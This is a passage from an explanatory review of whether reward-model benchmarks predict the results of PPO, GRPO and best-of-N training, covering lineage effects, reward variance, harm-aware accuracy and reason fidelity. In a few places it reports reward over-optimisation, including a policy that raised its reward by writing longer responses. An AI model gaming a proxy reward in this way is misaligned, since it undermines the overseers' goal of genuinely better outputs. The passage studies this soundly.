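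The same Llama-based reward models are the reason RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results well and PPO results badly. Over the 14 models, best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at about -0.54, again by calculation, so a benchmark that predicted best-of-16 results perfectly would predict PPO results badly.

### How much the benchmarks add to each other

The original RewardBench did no worse on these runs than its successors, perhaps because the benchmarks measure much the same thing. Malik and colleagues report that the five sets of scores correlate with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across all 17 reward models. RM-Bench correlates at 0.98 with both the original RewardBench and PPE's correctness set, so a linear fit to one benchmark's scores would account for about 96% of the variation in the other's.

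Without the three sabotaged models, the correlations range from 0.26, between the original RewardBench and PPE's human votes, to 0.90. The correlation between RM-Bench and the original RewardBench drops to 0.69. So the successors provide new information about usable reward models. RM-Bench and PPE's correctness set still agree fairly closely, at 0.87, though RM-Bench controls for style and PPE's set collects a policy's natural mistakes.

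The benchmarks differ in details, but they all test the reward model apart from the policy it will train. Controlling for style, adding wrong responses or finding new prompts doesn't help with these PPO runs, because none of these changes can show that the reward model and the policy come from different lineages.

### Other policies and other families

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, come closer to the missing crossed experiment. They trained four policies with PPO, using the same set of reward models for each, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The table shows the change from each policy's starting score.

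| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | -0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| POLAR-7B | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

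Reward models from the policy's own family have no obvious advantage. Skywork-Reward-8B, presumably the version built on Llama, does slightly worse on the Llama policy than the 27B model, which is built on Gemma. WorldPM, the largest, is the best of the five conventional reward models on every policy.

It is fairer to check whether a reward model does better with a policy from its own model family than its general quality would suggest. On average, the two InternLM reward models trail the two Skywork ones by 1.5 to 1.9 points on the Llama and Qwen policies but by only 0.2 on the InternLM policy, a relative gain of about 1.5 points. The Llama-based Skywork model also comes closest to the Gemma-based one on the Llama policy, though only by a few tenths of a point. Both comparisons point toward a lineage effect, but a much smaller one than in the Tulu runs. They may also be quite noisy, since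 the table gives only one result for each combination.

POLAR-7B improved the Llama policy the most even though it starts from an InternLM model, so a reward model of a different lineage can still produce large gains. It also receives a reference answer and scores the policy's response against it, which gives PPO information that ordinary reward models lack. Dou and colleagues found that a version with 1.8 billion parameters had similar accuracy on preference tests but brought the Llama policy only to 52.7, compared with 56.3 for the 7B version. Because the two versions have the same design, lineage can't be the only relevant difference between reward models that accuracy doesn't measure.

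A near-repeat of the Tulu experiment is more encouraging for benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and a KL weight of 0.05. Their reward models were built on various base models, and they replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a similar algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Scores on CARB, their benchmark of cultural knowledge and values, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks (a correlation above 0.77). M-RewardBench, a translated version of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

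If using different base models for the reward model and policy always lowered results by several points, a benchmark that ignores lineage would be unlikely to reach such a high correlation. Perhaps the penalty is smaller with GRPO, which usually rescales scores within each group of responses and so removes differences in scale. The correlation could also be high despite the mismatch because CARB resembles the downstream tests. Both concern culture, and GPT-4o helped to check CARB's items and graded two of the three downstream tests.

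Two other results suggest that the data matters at least as much as the base. In *PoEM* (2026), five small reward models built on various Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same preference data as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The best single one explained 84% of the variation in the larger model's scores for different responses to the same prompt. The best of nine reward models from other groups explained 43%. Reward models with different bases can therefore give similar scores if they share training data, at least on responses from a policy that has not yet been trained with them.

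*Chasing the Tail* (2025) keeps the lineage mismatch fixed, with a Llama-based reward model and a Qwen policy, and varies the preference data. The trained policy's win rate was 26.8% when the data contained the policy's own responses and 22.4% when it contained responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Mixing the two raised the win rate to 30.7%, but on HealthBench, a more objective test, the mixture gave no gain over the policy's own responses alone. GPT-4.1 both labelled the data and judged the win rates, so the improvement from mixing may partly reflect its preferences.

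### Copy the recipe, not the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to find out how the leaderboard's top reward model was trained and apply the same recipe to a base model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the top model itself. Lambert, a co-author, says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that the reward model should mirror the model being trained. For best-of-N or data filtering, he considers it reasonable to choose the benchmark's best model for one's domain.

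The Tulu runs include an example of this advice. The two highest-scoring reward models were trained from a Llama base on both preference datasets, with a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, for one pass. A reward model trained the same way from Tulu 3 8B SFT scores about four points lower on RewardBench 2 and about two points lower at best-of-16. But PPO with this model reaches 60.4, about five points more than with the Llama versions.

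These results support building the reward model on the same base as the policy, but not using RewardBench 2 to choose the training recipe, because every recipe that produced a decent reward model from the policy's lineage led to the same plateau. Reward models trained on the Tulu data alone worked as well as those trained on the combined data, even though they scored eight to twelve points lower on RewardBench 2 at some settings. A developer in this position would have done just as well by ignoring the leaderboard and following the older practice of building the first reward model on the policy's own SFT checkpoint.

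Following the advice also takes more work, because the developer has to train a reward model instead of downloading a finished one, and possibly train another whenever the policy's lineage changes. Copying a recipe requires the preference data, which some developers of leading reward models don't publish. For proprietary judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth in the published RewardBench 2 results, there is no recipe to copy.

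## What accuracy leaves out, and scores built to capture it

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks a benchmark's responses in the right order. PPO also depends on how far apart the rewards are, and it trains on responses that the policy generates. Several researchers have tried to measure how much this matters, and some have proposed metrics that take it into account.

### Two perfect rankings with different effects

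Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. It could also write gibberish, but it practically never does. Two reward models score the four responses:

| Response | Policy's probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 25% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | -1.0 | -1.00 |

Both reward models rank all four responses correctly, so both have 100% accuracy, and their scores cover the same range. But most of B's range separates gibberish from the other responses, and that separation doesn't help train a policy that never writes gibberish.

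Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number (a logit), which changes in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\left(R(y) - \bar{R}\right),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average score. With A the average is 0.375, and one update of size 1 raises the good response's probability from 25% to 30.3%. With B every change is a tenth as large, and the probability rises to only 25.5%. Training with B would take about ten times as long to reach the same point.

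With a KL penalty, the policy trained with B stays worse than the one trained with A, however long training runs. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy trained with A gives the good response 99% of the time, and the one trained with B only 43%. Best-of-N selection would give identical results with either reward model.

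The statistic that separates A from B is the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from $\bar{R}$ over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is 0.17 for A and 0.0017 for B. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance always slows this kind of training. For any fixed gain in true quality, the time needed is at least proportional to

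$$\left(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\right)^{-1/3},$$

with the variance measured before training starts. Dividing the variance by 100 therefore raises the minimum time by a factor of 4.6, and the actual slowdown can be worse, as it is here. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when the variance is low. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient can't recover quickly once training is under way.

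Razin and colleagues also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. If a reward model gives the best of 1,000 possible responses a high score and ranks the other 999 in reverse order, it gets only 0.2% of all pairs right. The policy still moves towards the best response, provided that it already writes that response often enough. This is an extreme case built for a proof. They stress that accurate reward models don't generally train policies badly, and that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train well and others badly.

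Multiplying all of B's scores by ten would fix the example, but it would not help a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because the same factor applies to every prompt. GRPO's usual rescaling within each prompt should remove much of the problem, although it also magnifies differences that are only noise. A large spread isn't good in itself, which is why RewardBench 2's Ties score penalises it among equally good answers.

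### Testing reward variance on a small policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a collection of other models' responses. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but gave scores that were closer together. They put all scores on a common scale, so the variances below are comparable.

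| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Place by gain in true reward after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

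(The places in the last column are worked out from the paper's rank correlations.)

Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at -0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and -0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, which makes sense because a reward model has to rank responses mostly correctly and give them clearly different scores.

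Much of this result comes from the squeezed model. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses give the same ranking, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. The evidence against relying on accuracy on other models' responses, which is what benchmarks mostly measure, is stronger. The reward model trained without any of the policy's own pairs had the highest such accuracy of the five, but it was the worst of all six for training the policy.

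For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than training directly on ArmoRM, whose variance was only 0.256. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the original policy. So high variance mainly helps in short runs, which are common in practice, and accuracy matters more as training goes on.

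A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance on every policy. Training with it also raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best true reward. Variance could also partly explain why Llama-based reward models did badly in RewardBench 2's PPO runs, but checking that would require their scores on the Tulu policy's responses.

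### Accuracy and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the link between accuracy and policy quality in a more ordinary setting. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the standard of true quality and tested the other nine against it, giving 90 pairings. The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct, so differences in lineage can't have affected the results.

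For each pairing, they compared the policy trained with the tested reward model ($\pi$) to one trained with the standard itself ($\pi^*$). With $J$ for a policy's average score under the standard and $\pi_0$ for the policy before training, they calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If the scores are 2.0 before training, 2.6 after training with the tested model and 3.0 after training with the standard, the ratio is 0.6. The regret is the remaining 40% of the possible gain, which is lost because the tested reward model is imperfect.

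| Agreement between accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and this ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Leaving ties aside, the Kendall figures mean that accuracy ordered 83% of reward-model pairs correctly for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. These conditions favor accuracy, since the reward models differ only in how noisy their labels were, and real ones differ in many other ways.

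Wen and colleagues changed the test set to see what would improve the forecast. Taking the responses from the policy itself made little difference to the forecast for PPO (0.65 instead of 0.61) and worsened it for best-of-N (0.64 instead of 0.75). This seems to contradict the Pythia results because the two experiments varied different things. Wen and colleagues varied label noise, which should hurt a reward model on responses from any source, whereas Razin and colleagues deliberately made reward models that were good on one source and bad on the other.

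The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained one of the best responses and a middling one, presumably because the policy's typical response soon becomes good under PPO. If so, a benchmark whose wrong answers are plainly bad tests reward models on distinctions that stop mattering early in PPO training.

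Using the same kind of prompt to measure accuracy and results helped only with best-of-N. In that setting, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, the correlation for maths was 0.15, lower than for any other category, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the maths results better. PPO trains on all the prompts together, so a weakness on one kind can affect the others.

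Using five responses per prompt instead of two, with accuracy still the metric, raised the correlation by only about 0.02 to 0.03. With a fixed labelling budget, the extra responses didn't clearly help for PPO. Calibration, which Thies and colleagues measured on RewardBench 2, had the lowest correlations of all the metrics tested, 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, which is one early and discouraging answer to their open question.

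### Over-optimisation as a test

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses may still misjudge the unusual ones that a policy learns to produce during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by optimising a policy against one reward model while tracking the policy's score under another, which they treated as the truth. They found that larger policies gain less from this optimisation but over-optimise by about the same amount, measured by the gap between the two scores. If that holds generally, a developer could test a reward model for over-optimisation on a small policy and apply the result to a larger one.

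Wen and colleagues asked whether accuracy already contains this information. In the mildest case, the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve, with spreads $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, then a response that scores one point above average is on average only

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

points better than average. They link $d$ to accuracy numerically, but the relation simplifies to

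$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

About a fifth of any gain in score is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine tenths at 90%. This kind of noise shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses, and two reward models with the same accuracy would over-optimise equally.

In the experiment, when the standard was the reward model trained on clean labels, selecting from more and more responses rarely lowered true quality. When the standard was the reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, quality eventually fell for nearly every tested model, including models with similar accuracy to those in the first case. Accuracy therefore didn't predict whether quality would level off or fall. However, a standard trained with 15% wrong labels may represent human judgement poorly, and the falls may partly reflect its quirks.

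An evaluation based on over-optimisation would plot true quality against the policy's distance from its starting point and compare reward models by where the curve bends. For best-of-N the distance needs no training run, since the KL divergence is approximately

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 0.6 for four responses and 2.5 for 32. PPE's best-of-N curves already come close to this, with checked answers as the truth, though their end scores were poor predictors of its DPO results. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the policy trained with the 7B reward model gained reward by writing longer responses, a curve of true quality against response length might have been more useful than another accuracy score.

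### Ignoring the harmless errors

Shang and colleagues still measure accuracy but don't count mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. Their theory sorts reward errors by their effect on the policy, and some errors are useful. Suppose a policy writes the best response to a prompt 5% of the time and a mediocre one 50% of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8. Three bad responses share the other 45% and each have a reward of -1. The policy's average reward is then 0. By the update rule above, the mediocre response's logit grows by 0.40 and the best one's by only 0.05, because the policy writes the best one so rarely. Training shifts probability to the mediocre response and can stall there for a very long time.

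If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response -1, the average reward drops to -0.9. The best response's logit now grows by 0.095 and all the others shrink, so the mistake helps the policy reach the best response sooner.

For real reward models nobody knows the true rewards, so the practical version is cruder. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below the chosen one or below the policy's own average on that prompt:

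$$R(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) < \max\left\{R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}),\; \bar{R}(x)\right\}.$$

If a reward model scores the chosen response 1.0 and the rejected one 1.4, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count it if the policy's responses to the prompt average 2.0, since training would push the policy away from both responses. If they average 1.2, the error counts, because training would make the policy produce the rejected response more often. To estimate the average, Shang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

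They tested the idea with 13 reward models, scoring from 30.6 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true reward. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by training with the top-scoring reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, choosing by accuracy | Loss, choosing by harm-aware accuracy | Loss, choosing by RewardBench 2 leaderboard |
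|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | -0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | -0.21 | -0.18 | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

(All figures are calculated from the published results, so they may differ slightly from the paper's charts.)

Harm-aware accuracy helps on the two Llama policies and makes little difference to the correlation on the others. Both perfect choices are the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, so the 0% figures are partly luck. On the Qwen policy, the new score is almost identical to the old one. That policy hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions, and its average response probably scores so low that hardly any rejected responses score lower. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to responses the policy is unlikely to write, as their theory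 suggests, but this didn't consistently help.

These accuracies were measured on the prompts used in training. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts instead, it predicted the trained policy's performance much less well. For the OLMo policy, the rank correlation between accuracy and performance was about -0.89 by the published figures, so the reward models that scored best on the benchmark produced some of the worst policies.

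No fixed score could have ranked the reward models correctly for every policy, because one small model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, was the best teacher for the OLMo policy and the worst for the other three. Its accuracy on the training prompts, 82.8%, was higher than that of seven of the other twelve reward models. Yet the 1B Llama policy deteriorated when trained with it, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons, compared with 70% for the 3B Llama policy. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this deterioration, since it ranked the model in the middle of the field for the 1B policy. A low RewardBench 2 score does not reliably identify a poor teacher either. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scored 39.0, but RM-Gemma-2B scored only 30.6 and was the second-best teacher for both the OLMo policy and the 3B Llama policy.

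### The choice of truth

All these correlations depend on which reward model stands in for human judgement. Shang and colleagues repeated the test on the 1B Llama policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in that role. The reported correlation rose from -0.11 to 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. They point out that harm-aware accuracy is still ahead, but ordinary accuracy now also correlates well, even though the policy hasn't changed.

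Five of the candidates belong to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the new ground-truth model, and they took the top five places. They presumably agree with its labels and train policies toward its preferences because they share its training data. Across the other eight reward models, the correlations are still 0.51 and 0.67. The gains also varied between repeated runs here, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 for many reward models, which is larger than most of the gaps between the models.

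I think the weak correlations with ArmoRM may therefore reflect differences between its scoring and that of newer reward models as much as how good a metric accuracy is. Harm-aware accuracy also kept its advantage when GPT-4 was the judge, which provides a partial outside check. But GPT-4 is another language model, and none of these experiments used human votes.

Forecasts are also weak outside synthetic tests of this kind. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) predicts downstream results better than the benchmarks it was compared with, yet its Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A benchmark with correlations like these would rank roughly six in ten pairs of reward models correctly.

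### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Generative reward models explain their verdicts, so a benchmark can check the explanation as well as the verdict. *R-Align* uses the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response is kind and happens to contain a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A reward model that prefers the kind response because of its bullet points has the right answer for the wrong reason. In PPO, it would also reward bullet points in responses that aren't kind.

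The paper calls such cases spurious correctness, and its fidelity score is the share of pairs in which both the verdict and the reason are right. For instance, RRM-32B, a reward model trained to reason, picks the better response in 74.7% of pairs from HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts have a bad reason. Its fidelity score is therefore

$$0.747 \times (1 - 0.590) = 0.306.$$

Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge, has almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, but a fidelity score of 44.5%.

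Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human reviewers. For RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, which come with labels only, it was given the correct verdict and asked to justify it. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether each reward model's reason matched the reference. Its judgments agreed well with human annotators' (F1 of 0.90), but that check covered only 53 examples from one dataset and one reward model.

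For the downstream test, the team used PPO to train Qwen3-8B as the policy. The reward model compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another model and returned +1 for a win and -1 otherwise. Responses that were much too long also got -1. The reward rose steadily with both RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B eventually got worse, a difference that the reward models' accuracy had not predicted.

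Across all the reward models tested, fidelity on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average score on eight outside tests, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. The paper doesn't state how many reward models this covers, but the published numbers fit seven. Full policy results are listed for six of them. The seventh is RRM-32B, and leaving it out changes the comparison a great deal.

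| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.)

Fidelity is still ahead on all three benchmarks, but most of its lead on HelpSteer3 comes from one reward model that looked fine on accuracy and then ruined the policy. Fidelity detected this failure, which is the kind developers most need to detect, but it is only one case with one policy. With seven reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99 for the 0.947 correlation and from about -0.53 to 0.88 for the 0.366 correlation.

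The seven reward models also aren't a neutral sample. Four are the team's own, trained from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two of those were trained to give both the right verdict and the right reason, which is nearly the same as training for a high fidelity score. These two produced the best policies for their sizes. At 14B, the policy averaged 61.7 with the reward model trained on both and 59.4 with the one trained on verdicts alone. At 8B, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. These gains of about two points, with the same data and base model, are arguably better evidence for checking reasons than the correlation is.

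In one comparison, by contrast, accuracy correctly predicted the direction of the policy's change and fidelity didn't. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4, although a difference of 0.3 could easily be noise.

Reasons are also harder to mark than verdicts. Two people can prefer the same response for different but equally good reasons, and the score penalises whichever reason is missing from Gemini 3 Pro's reference. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest fidelity on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, with bad reasons in only 1.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2. That result is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the reference reasons and marked the answers. The paper replies that other strong models also do well, which suggests that the reasons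 are fairly objective.

A bigger limit for developers is that they can't compute a fidelity score for ordinary classifiers, which return a number without a reason. These include the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have the highest scores on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.
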